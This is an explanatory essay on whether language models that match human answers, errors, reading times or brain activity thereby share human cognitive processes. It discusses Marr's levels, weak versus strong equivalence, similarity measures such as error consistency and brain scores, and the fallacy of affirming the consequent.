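# Human and language-model cognition: why matching outputs do not establish matching processes

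## What is being compared: answers, processes and mechanisms

Large language models are computer programs that generate text by predicting it, and their answers, including their mistakes, often resemble people's. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note that models, like people, are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, and that GPT-4 (2023) broke the rules of probability in patterns similar to people's. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program that answers as people do also works as people do, in some useful sense.

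People and some language models both favour 7 when asked to pick a number. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compares their answers. The human data come from the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9 and added the results of three earlier studies. Of 1,770 people, 28.4% chose 7, nearly three times an even share. For the model data, Ansari asked open models of at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for a random integer from 1 to 10. Among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, 7 was the most probable answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. The preference seems to persist in larger models. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same strong preference for 7 in tuned models of 70 billion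 parameters.

By itself, the match shows only that people's and models' responses to this question correlate, not that the same kind of process causes both. Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people look for a digit that will seem spontaneous. 0 and 1 are endpoints, 5 is a midpoint, 2, 4, 6 and 8 form one familiar group and 3, 6 and 9 another, which leaves 7. If models used a similar search, traces of it should appear at other ranges too, but Ansari found only some of them. The tuned models almost never gave the lowest or highest number allowed, but they showed little avoidance of midpoints, and their most common favourite for the range 1 to 20 was 14, an even number. They also avoided multiples of ten, which play no part in the conjecture. People may share this habit, since *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of ten were the least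 popular choices between 1 and 100.

### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A separate routine picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end of the answer comes up. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. If a model's vocabulary splits 17 into "1" and "7", then

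P(17) = P("1" | prompt) × P("7" | prompt, "1") × P(stop | prompt, "17").

The last factor distinguishes the answer 1 from the answer 17, which begins with the same token. Ansari calculated this product for every integer in each range, so the figure of 28 in 33 comes from the models' probabilities rather than from sampled replies.

The probabilities come from training, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe in stages. In pre-training, developers gather a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust the model's parameters Θ to raise the quantity

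L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ).

Here uᵢ is the actual token at position i, and the model predicts it from the k tokens before it. L rises when the model assigns more probability to what people wrote next. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses, then reward outputs that people, or a second model that imitates their ratings, prefer. For mathematics and code, they reward answers that pass a program's checks.

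Pretraining and post-training both affect which random numbers a model gives. In 11 of the 16 base models that Ansari kept for the 1-to-10 range, 7 was already the most probable answer, though by a much smaller margin than in tuned models. Post-training made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that could be compared, sometimes drastically. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave 17 a probability of 0.031, close to the 0.033 of an even distribution, while the tuned version gave it 0.9996. Other tuned models strongly favored 15. West and Potts found that post-training also made models avoid repeats, as people do. In sequences of ten random integers, base models repeated numbers about as often as a true random source does, whereas tuned models mostly avoided repeating them.

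*Deterministic or probabilistic?* offers an explanation for all this: a system that predicts the next probable token passes on the preferences of the people who wrote the text. It need not search for a digit that looks spontaneous. The explanation is plausible, but Ansari did not test the part of it that says post-training data carry human habits of number choice. The explanation also does not rule out that the model learned to do such a search, because developers choose the training objective but leave training to find the internal steps that serve it.

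### Three levels of description

Cognitive scientists usually separate these questions using the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, in which an information-processing system needs description at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves, why, and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Ku and colleagues illustrate the computational level with Marr's cash register. The total must not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and requirements like this identify arithmetic as the problem to be solved. These requirements don't determine whether the machine adds in decimal or binary, or whether it uses gears or chips.

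Sorting shows the gap between the top two levels more exactly. Suppose two people each have a row of ten numbered cards to put in ascending order. One scans the whole row for the smallest card, moves it to the front, then does the same with the remaining nine, and so on (selection sort). The other takes each card in turn and moves it left past every larger card until it meets a smaller one (insertion sort). Both always finish with the same row, but the number of comparisons they make can differ. Selection sort always takes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 comparisons. Insertion sort also takes 45 if the cards start in reverse order, but only 9 if they start out sorted, because each card after the first is compared only with the card to its left.

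| Level | Sorting ten cards | A model asked for a number |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem, and why? | Put the cards in ascending order | Predict the next token, and after post-training also earn high ratings |
| Algorithmic: which steps, over which representations? | Selection or insertion | Largely unknown |
| Implementational: which physical parts? | Eyes and hands, or a chip | Numerical units running on computer chips |

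For language models, the bottom row is easy to fill in. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers understand the substrate of these systems very well, unlike that of the brain. Ku and colleagues add that the training objective is also known exactly, because people wrote it. The middle row, the process, is missing for both language models and people, so a comparison of processes usually has an unknown on both sides.

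Matching answers don't establish that a person and a model are solving the same problem, even when both are asked to count the letters in a list. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Testing it only on lists of 30 letters would have made it look able to count.

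The number of levels varies because they are a way of sorting questions, and people with different questions divide them differently. Marr had earlier listed four levels instead of three in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with an extra one where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which deals with machine consciousness, splits implementation into three levels.

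### Weak and strong equivalence

The two card sorters are weakly equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs. The term comes from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who contrasted it with strong equivalence, where two systems also reach those outputs by the same algorithm over the same kinds of representation. Pylyshyn added that the systems must share a functional architecture, the basic operations from which they build everything else. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, describes this architecture as what is built into the information processor. For example, if one card sorter could see the smallest of ten cards at a glance, "find the smallest" would be one step for that person and nine comparisons for anyone else, and it would be odd to say that they followed the same procedure.

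In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) use "strong" equivalence more loosely than Pylyshyn does. They mean a match on seven features of how a solver works, such as trying and revising, or tolerating uncertainty. They rename Pylyshyn's stricter standard "hard" equivalence because, they argue, a brain and a language model will not meet it and do not need to. In both terminologies, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, checks only for weak equivalence.

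What weak equivalence conceals depends on how much an observer records. Someone who saw only the finished rows could not tell selection from insertion, but someone who handed over cards already in order and timed the sorting could. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison of 97 people with 150 runs of AI agents, which are models that operate software. On CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, people and agents scored alike but clicked the tiles in different orders. Overall scores matched on 13 of 30 short tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the scores could barely separate people from agents (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one given measures of how each run unfolded reached 0.88.

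A difference in click orders is good evidence that the processes differ somewhere. But click orders are still behaviour, so if they had matched, that would only have shown that the outputs agreed in finer detail, and another algorithm might still have produced the same orders.

### Two clocks

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) describe two mantelpiece clocks that look identical from the front and show the same time, but one contains clockwork and the other a digital circuit. Studying the circuit would not show how the clockwork fits together. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Guest and Martin allow that a model might be exactly like human cognition internally. But they argue that matching behaviour cannot establish this, and that inferring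 it from behaviour commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

Multiple realisability applies at two levels, since different algorithms can solve the same problem and different devices can run the same algorithm. Many loose arguments about language models confuse these levels. A model runs on chips and a brain on neurons, but this does not show that their algorithms differ, because a person sorting cards and a laptop sorting numbers can both use insertion sort. Nor can we infer that a model and a brain use the same algorithm because they solve the same problem.

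The same reasoning weakens some older claims about people. Psychologists long took certain human abilities as evidence that the mind applies rules to discrete symbols, as a conventional computer program does. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that many of these arguments have lost their force now that neural networks, which have no such rules built in, show similar behaviour. People may still use such rules, but the behaviour is weaker evidence for them than it seemed when only people were known to produce it.

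### Behaviourism and functionalism

A philosophical behaviourist would see less of a problem here, because on this view being in a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Wanting to look spontaneous, for example, is just a disposition to give answers like 7 when someone asks for a number. Two systems with all the same dispositions would share all their mental states, and looking inside them would reveal nothing more about their minds.

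Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. For example, the wish to look spontaneous leads someone to pick the digit 7 only if they also believe that 5 looks too obvious. With a different belief, the same wish would lead to another digit. Functionalism allows for machine minds because it does not matter whether neurons or chips sustain these relations. Matching outputs are not enough under this view, although people sometimes think they are. The definition includes the relations among inner states, so a system that produced every right answer without them would lack the mental state in question.

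Some of the terms used in this debate make it easy to confuse matching outputs with matching processes. When Guest and Martin speak of a system's "functional role", they mean a high-level description of what it does with its inputs, such as "children perform addition". Functionalism requires far more than that. "Computational" is also ambiguous. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that Marr's computational level concerns the mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas computational functionalism is a thesis about the information processing in between, which Marr called algorithmic.

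### Same at which level?

No two systems share a process in every detail, so "the same process" always means the same at some level of description. Guest and Martin give the example of speculative execution, a technique by which modern processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out early. Two computers can run the same program while their processors do different things in different orders. They then share a process at the level of the program but not at the level of the processor.

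Two commentaries on the use of language models in linguistics, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, argue that a match with human behaviour at Marr's computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about the levels below. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to the commentaries, grants that the differences between humans and models are important and argues that the task is to find the right way to abstract away from them. This is reasonable, provided that researchers state how far their abstraction goes. With a coarser description, humans and models are more likely to count as sharing a process, but finding that they do is less informative.

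The claim that "people and models pick 7 by the same process" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the level of description. If it means that both avoid the ends of the range, it describes a regularity in outputs and is true of the tuned models in Ansari's study. If it is about physical parts, it is plainly false. The interesting reading is about algorithms, and says that both reject candidates for looking too obvious until one is left. So far, this is a conjecture even about people.

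## How similarity between people and models is measured

Psychologists record people's choices, ratings and response times, while a language model produces probabilities for tokens and activations, which are the values its internal units take as it processes a text. To compare the two, researchers need a linking hypothesis, an assumption that ties a quantity in the model to a human measurement. A common one is that people take longer to read words that the model gave a low probability. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can fit human data well under one linking hypothesis and poorly under another.

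### Four stages of a comparison

Shah and colleagues divide a comparison into four stages. Their running example is work by Webb and colleagues on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the shape that completes a grid.

1. Adapt the task. Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits that stand for type, size and colour, so that a text model could take the test.
2. Choose a linking hypothesis. Researchers could ask the model for an answer, compare the probabilities it gives to the candidate answers, or look in its activations for the relations that solve the puzzle.
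3. Compare the results with human data, including errors and the effect of difficulty, and especially in the conditions on which rival theories disagree.
4. Compare several models, or versions of one model with different training or missing parts, to find out what the match depends on.

Completing the first three stages with a single model shows at most that a model of this kind can reproduce the human pattern.

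Researchers still need a linking hypothesis when they ask a model directly, using the same instructions they give people, because its answers can change with the wording and format of the prompt, and a general tendency to say yes can inflate agreement. Other researchers link the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning to people's response times. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this evidence is only correlational.

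Seven measures cover most of the literature:

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right and wrong answers | Two percentages |
| Item-level correlation | Average human and model response to each item | A correlation, often squared |
| Error consistency | Whether each system was right on each item | Agreement beyond chance, at most 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | The model's probability for each choice people made | Average misfit (lower is better) |
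| Surprisal | The model's probability for each word, and reading times | How well improbability predicts slow reading |
| Representational similarity | Activations and brain recordings for the same texts | Correlation between two lists of distances |
| Brain prediction | Activations and brain recordings for the same texts | Correlation between predicted and recorded activity |

### Accuracy and item-level correlation

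Two systems can have the same accuracy but get different items wrong. Suppose each answers 80% of items correctly. If they fail on the same items, they are both right or both wrong on every item. If their failures never overlap, both are right on 60% of items and only one is right on the other 40%.

Matching people on one test is also weak evidence that a model will match them on another. Tenenbaum (2026) reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard American high-school mathematics contest, but scored below 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. A person with a perfect AIME score would be unlikely to score that low on the children's contest.

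Item-level correlation uses more of the data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, used it to compare 50 language models with people on 258 experiments from 100 papers, on topics such as who deserves blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. They ran each model ten times per item. For rating questions they paired the model's average rating with the human average, and for multiple-choice questions they paired the share of runs in which the model chose an option with the share of people who chose it. If xᵢ is the model's value for item i and yᵢ the human value, the correlation is

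r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all items. Wu and colleagues report its square, R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend.

The best models reached an average R² of 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. To estimate the highest achievable score, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves, which gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92 after a correction for sample size. Noisy human data do not seem to explain the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is also little sign that the models differed from people by outperforming them. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracies, people averaged 0.79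 and Gemini 0.73, and Gemini resembled people more where it did relatively well.

R² misses several kinds of difference. A model whose ratings are always half of people's ratings gets an R² of 1, and so does one whose ratings run in exactly the opposite direction, because squaring removes the sign. Comparing averages can also hide differences. If half the participants answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that always answers 50 has the same mean. Shah and colleagues add that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the contrast the experiment was designed to test.

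Wu and colleagues therefore also compared whole distributions of answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.10 on text, against 0.05 between halves of the human sample. But the models hardly varied their answers from run to run, so for this measure the researchers asked them to state a distribution over the options instead. This changes the linking hypothesis, because someone may be able to describe how a crowd's answers will split without knowing how anyone in the crowd decides.

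### Error consistency

Psychologists who study perception have long wanted to predict responses to individual stimuli as well as averages. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency for this purpose. It measures whether two systems fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would lead us to expect. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a proportion of items equal to

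c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With c_obs for the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when both systems are accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

A positive κ may seem to show that two systems work in similar ways, but they need not share anything except a sense of which items are hard. Take two systems that are each right on 80% of items. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Now suppose that half the items are easy, and both systems always get them right. The other half are hard, and each system gets them right 60% of the time, independently of the other. On the easy items they always agree. On the hard ones they agree with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 ×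 0.4 = 0.52. Observed agreement is the average of 1 and 0.52, which is 0.76, so

κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25.

A blurred photograph or a question about an obscure fact is hard for almost any system, whatever steps it takes. *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that error consistency generally reflects such shared difficulty, because it is a rescaled covariance between two systems' success on each item. Observed agreement exceeds chance agreement by exactly twice that covariance. In the example, each system's chance of success is 0.2 above its average on easy items and 0.2 below it on hard ones, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the excess agreement is 0.08.

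Copying can produce the same score. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, consider a system that copies another's responses some of the time and otherwise responds independently. When the two are equally accurate, κ equals the probability of copying. Copying a quarter of the responses would produce an agreement of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76, the same as in the example, where neither system copied the other.

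Geirhos and colleagues say that consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, because different algorithms can give the same output, as with the two card sorters. I would qualify even the claim that they are necessary.

In the example, κ is 0 on the hard items alone. It would also be 0 if the two systems were copies of one program whose errors came from random noise. A shared strategy guarantees consistent errors only when that strategy determines which items the systems get wrong.

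Klein and colleagues show that κ cannot be high when the two systems' accuracies differ a lot, is 0 whenever exactly one system is perfect, and is undefined when both are. Estimates of κ are also so noisy that, even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2, roughly the gap between people and machines in a well-known benchmark of vision models. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed that benchmark, the general gap remained, but many differences between individual models were not statistically significant.

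In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks made errors very consistent with one another's. On line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture, though, the networks' errors were barely more consistent with people's than expected by chance. That gap has since narrowed, at least on some tasks. *More Accurate, Less Human* tests how vision models group parts of an image. In its tests, the strongest recent models reached a κ of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, above the average between two people.

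### Probabilities of choices and words

Negative log-likelihood scores a model on the probability it gave to what people actually did. For N choices c₁ to c_N, its average is

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(cᵢ | situation i).

Suppose 70% of people prefer a safe payment to a gamble. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the safe payment a probability of 0.7 gets the best possible score, 0.611. A model that gives it 0.99 scores 1.389, twice as bad as guessing, although it correctly identifies the more popular choice. The measure penalises the overconfidence that Ansari found in tuned models' choices of random numbers. Researchers also used it to score Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices.

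The best possible NLL depends on how much people vary, so a score means little without a baseline and an estimate of that limit. Two models that assign the same probabilities also get the same NLL, even if they compute those probabilities differently. For example, one model might arrive at a probability of 0.7 by comparing the payoffs, and another by reproducing a memorized frequency of safe choices in similar studies.

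The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | preceding words), so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The usual linking hypothesis is that reading time rises with surprisal. To test it, researchers fit a regression that predicts the time people spend on each word from its surprisal, length and frequency, and check whether surprisal improves the prediction, which it often does. Tenenbaum notes that even GPT-2, a small and old model, predicts the extra time people take over a sentence with a surprising twist.

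Shah and colleagues report that larger models do not necessarily match reading times better, and that surprisal calculated from a model's intermediate layers sometimes fits human data better than surprisal from its final output. One might expect better predictors to match reading times better if people and models shared a process of prediction. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. Early on, models that improved at predicting words also improved at predicting reading times and brain activity, but these correlations faded once the models surpassed people at predicting words. In a shorter account of the work, AlKhamissi (2025) places the strong relationship in roughly the first two billion tokens. One plausible reason it fades is that a very good predictor assigns high probability to words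 that no reader would expect, so its surprisal is low where people slow down.

Even a perfect fit between a model's surprisal and human data would not show that the model and people use the same process. Surprisal depends only on the probability of a word, and a system could arrive at that probability by building a grammatical tree, recalling similar sentences or in some other way.

### Comparing internal representations

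Measures of internal states seem to get closer to the process than measures of outputs do. In a typical study, people read or listen to a text in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers give the same text to a model and save the activations from its layers, the successive stages of its processing.

No voxel corresponds to a particular unit in the model, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the distances within each set. Four sentences, for example, form six pairs. For each pair, researchers calculate how much the model's activations differ, often as one minus their correlation, and then do the same for the brain responses. The score is the correlation between the two lists of six distances. For n sentences, each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries.

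A high score means that sentences that produce very different activity in the model also tend to produce very different activity in the brain, but it does not show why. If both systems respond strongly to sentence length, the score will be high regardless of how either one processes grammar or meaning.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, used the method to compare 23 language models with fMRI data. Similarity to the brain rose with model size and training data, and post-training increased it further. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who used regression instead, found that size did not reliably predict similarity once they compared the same number of units from each model.

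AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the measures by giving models random tokens in place of the sentences people had read. A sound measure should give a much lower score for random tokens. Centered kernel alignment, which is related to representational similarity analysis, gave them about as high a score as the real text, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Representational similarity analysis distinguished real from random text less well than regression did.

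### Predicting brain activity

Regression looks for a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts the response of each voxel. If xᵢ is the list of activations for sentence i and yᵢ is the voxel's response, the usual method, ridge regression, finds the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ · w)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers then use w to predict responses to text left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the raw brain score. Because brain recordings are noisy, researchers often divide the raw score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well other people's brains predict the same responses. A raw score of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 becomes 0.5.

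The weights come from the researchers' regression, and neither the model nor the brain need contain anything like them. The regression can also have far more features than sentences to fit. Each layer of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 1,600 activations, while one experiment in a widely used data set has responses to only 384 sentences. Some combination of activations may therefore predict a voxel's response for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles language.

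Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting brain activity, and that GPT-2 XL accounted for all the explainable variance in one data set. They took this as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) warned against relying on scores of how well models predict brain activity. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a larger reanalysis of the three data sets from the 2021 study, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) traced much of the effect to two sources.

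The 2021 study assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random. Brain signals change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other, and a test sentence often had neighbours in the fitting set. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no words and represents only which stimuli are close together in time. Under random assignment, it predicted brain activity as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three data sets. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, its score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. The link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity was no longer significant among models that take context into account.

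The other source is simple features of the text. Hadidi and colleagues used the position of a word or sentence and, in the two fMRI data sets, the number of words per recording. For the passages they added GloVe, a set of word vectors in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears. They then calculated how much of the variance that GPT-2 XL explains these features also explain:

Ω = 1 − [R²(simple + GPT-2 XL) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT-2 XL).

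If GPT-2 XL alone explained 10% of the variance, the simple features alone 8%, and both together 10%, Ω would be 80%. The actual results below come from tests that held out whole passages, sentences or stories.

| Material and recording | People | Share also explained by simple features | Where GPT-2 XL added significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages, fMRI | 10 | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
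| Single sentences, electrodes on the brain | 5 | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | 5 | Nearly 100% | None of 60 regions |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL, whose parameters are random, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98%.

The simpler explanations, which account for at least 80% of the match, can still involve language. GloVe carries information about word meaning, and position may stand in for linguistic processing, since activity at many electrodes rises over a sentence as its meaning builds up. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that small data sets may put large models at a disadvantage. Still, the results show that these data cannot support the more interesting explanations over the simpler ones. The group's earlier preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, used stronger language than the published paper,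 which says that only some of the apparent alignment is spurious and that many studies avoid these problems.

### The defence of brain scores

In a signed review of Hadidi and colleagues' preprint, Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, fully accepted the criticism of random assignment but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Most of the studies Nastase checked had held out continuous stretches of data, and many had controlled for word rate since at least 2016. Hadidi and colleagues likewise found that only one of the 28 studies they surveyed on other data sets used random assignment. Nastase also pointed out that the preprint's three data sets are small and unusual, and that a study with about 100 people in each of two kinds of recording found a link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity.

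AlKhamissi and colleagues, with Schrimpf among the senior authors, adopted stricter scoring themselves. When they held out whole topics, the raw scores of trained models fell by half. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. Attention, which combines information across words, and the encoding of word position contributed most to the untrained models' scores. This fits Hadidi and colleagues' finding that position and word rate explain an untrained model's scores, and it suggests that training adds something beyond those two factors.

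Training seems to raise brain scores more by teaching models grammar than by teaching them to think. In the same study, brain scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, around when the models mastered grammatical rules, then levelled off or declined while the models' world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. The recordings came from the language network, brain regions that respond selectively to language, so even a sound brain score from these regions is poor evidence that a model reasons as people do.

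*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) answers other objections. Correlations between models and brains held when the researchers compressed the activations to fewer dimensions and when they used different similarity measures, and they appeared only in models trained on human language. But this study also found that information about position was key to the scores.

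*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. To pass, a model had to beat strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a candidate mechanism from its features, and approach the reliability of the brain data. None of 146 comparisons passed. The test can detect real structure, since an artificial signal passed every stage and repeated recordings in one data set passed the test of similarity between brains. In another data set, however, even one person's brain data failed that test when compared with another person's. Only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons had a positive raw correlation, so the analysis mostly did not reproduce the effect that the controls were supposed to explain. I take this as a reason for caution about these data rather than as a refutation of brain scores in general.

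### Why internal matches are still correlations

A text-only model can predict activity in the auditory cortex. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) explains that longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a brain region that tracks the number of sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted the model's information about word length, it could no longer predict this activity. In an earlier analysis, *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), removing information about the number of letters lowered the original prediction score by more than 30% in early auditory regions. Toneva adds that the group noticed the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well.

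The same thing can happen wherever two systems process the same text. Each contains information about many properties of that text, and those properties correlate with one another. A regression can show that a model's activations contain enough information to predict a brain response, but not that the model and the brain calculate that information in the same way or use it for the same purpose. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which is sympathetic to these comparisons, claims only that there is at least some correspondence between models' representations and those of the language network, but not a one-to-one match.

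Some researchers want stricter tests. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a person's brain activity no more than one person's differs from another's. In vision research, *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model that matches one brain region also reproduces that region's pattern of similarity to other regions. These patterns are very stable across people. Models with nearly equal scores on single regions differed sharply on this test, and even top-ranked models often failed it.

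Other studies look for similarities that are harder to explain by shared features of the text. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Models and brains generated representations in a similar order, with the first layers matching early brain responses best. This is more direct evidence about the process than a single score, because an algorithm is partly defined by the order of its steps. Still, almost any system that understands speech has to identify words before working out what a sentence means, so quite different algorithms could share this order.

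Brain scores are also supported by a successful test of prediction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based model to choose sentences predicted to strongly drive or suppress the language network, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. This rules out the possibility that the model merely fitted quirks of old recordings. But the response depended mainly on surprisal and whether the sentence was well formed, and many kinds of system could be sensitive to both.

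*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes further by training models to predict brain activity badly while preserving their ability to predict words in the same texts. These models did worse on language tests, especially tests of meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance. But brain responses to language carry information about meaning and grammar, so removing whatever predicts those responses from a model is likely to remove some of that information too. This explanation is less demanding because a model would need the information to pass the tests even if it used it in a completely different way from people.

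## Why a match does not imply a shared process

In 2015, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that artificial neural networks could account for activity in the brain's visual system, and called them "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing. Guest and Martin collected similar claims from the research literature and wrote out the reasoning behind them in formal logic. Let P be the statement that a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, and Q the statement that the model works the way people do.

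### Affirming the consequent

On Guest and Martin's reading, the argument runs as follows:

1. If P, then Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

This form, modus ponens, is valid, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first premise. Guest and Martin think that nobody believes this premise about something as complex as a brain once it is stated explicitly. They cite an analysis, subtitled "a cautionary tale", in which the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlates with the price of cryptocurrency, yet nobody infers that mouse brains and currency markets work alike.

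Researchers can defend the premise that if a model works as people do, its data should resemble theirs. But if a model's data resemble people's, it does not follow that the model works as they do. Logicians call that mistaken inference affirming the consequent. If a student copied from the answer key, all the answers will be right, but a perfect paper does not show that the student copied.

Researchers do not treat the original premise consistently either. Anyone who accepts "if P, then Q" must also accept the step from "not Q" to "not P", known as modus tollens. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network labels it a gibbon. Such a network does not do what people do, so by modus tollens its judgements of ordinary photographs should not correlate with human judgements. They do correlate, so the premise is false.

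Guest and Martin observe that researchers rarely draw this conclusion and instead decide that the network needs different training or a different design, or that its error is somehow human-like after all. Researchers are just as lenient when a model shows superhuman memory. They therefore treat a match as evidence about the mind but a mismatch only as a reason to adjust the model.

There is a partial excuse for treating successful and failed predictions differently. A hypothesis predicts data only when combined with further assumptions, for example about the training data or the linking hypothesis, and when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. But the same assumptions can also produce a match to which the hypothesis contributed nothing, so the excuse does not justify the different treatment.

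### From logic to odds

One objection is that science is inductive. Confirmed predictions make scientists more confident in a theory, but no experiment proves a theory deductively. Guest and Martin accept this and say they do not want deductive rules applied to inductive problems. They also note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They reply that such an inference requires good explanations to choose from, and that an induction requires facts that justify it. In an example they take from the philosopher John Norton, we can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from one sample because elements are uniform, but we can infer little about one piece of wax from another because waxes are mixtures.

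Probability theory makes the dispute more exact. Let S be the hypothesis that a person and a model share a process, at some stated level of description, and D the hypothesis that their processes differ. If M is a match, then

P(S | M) / P(D | M) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(M | S) / P(M | D)].

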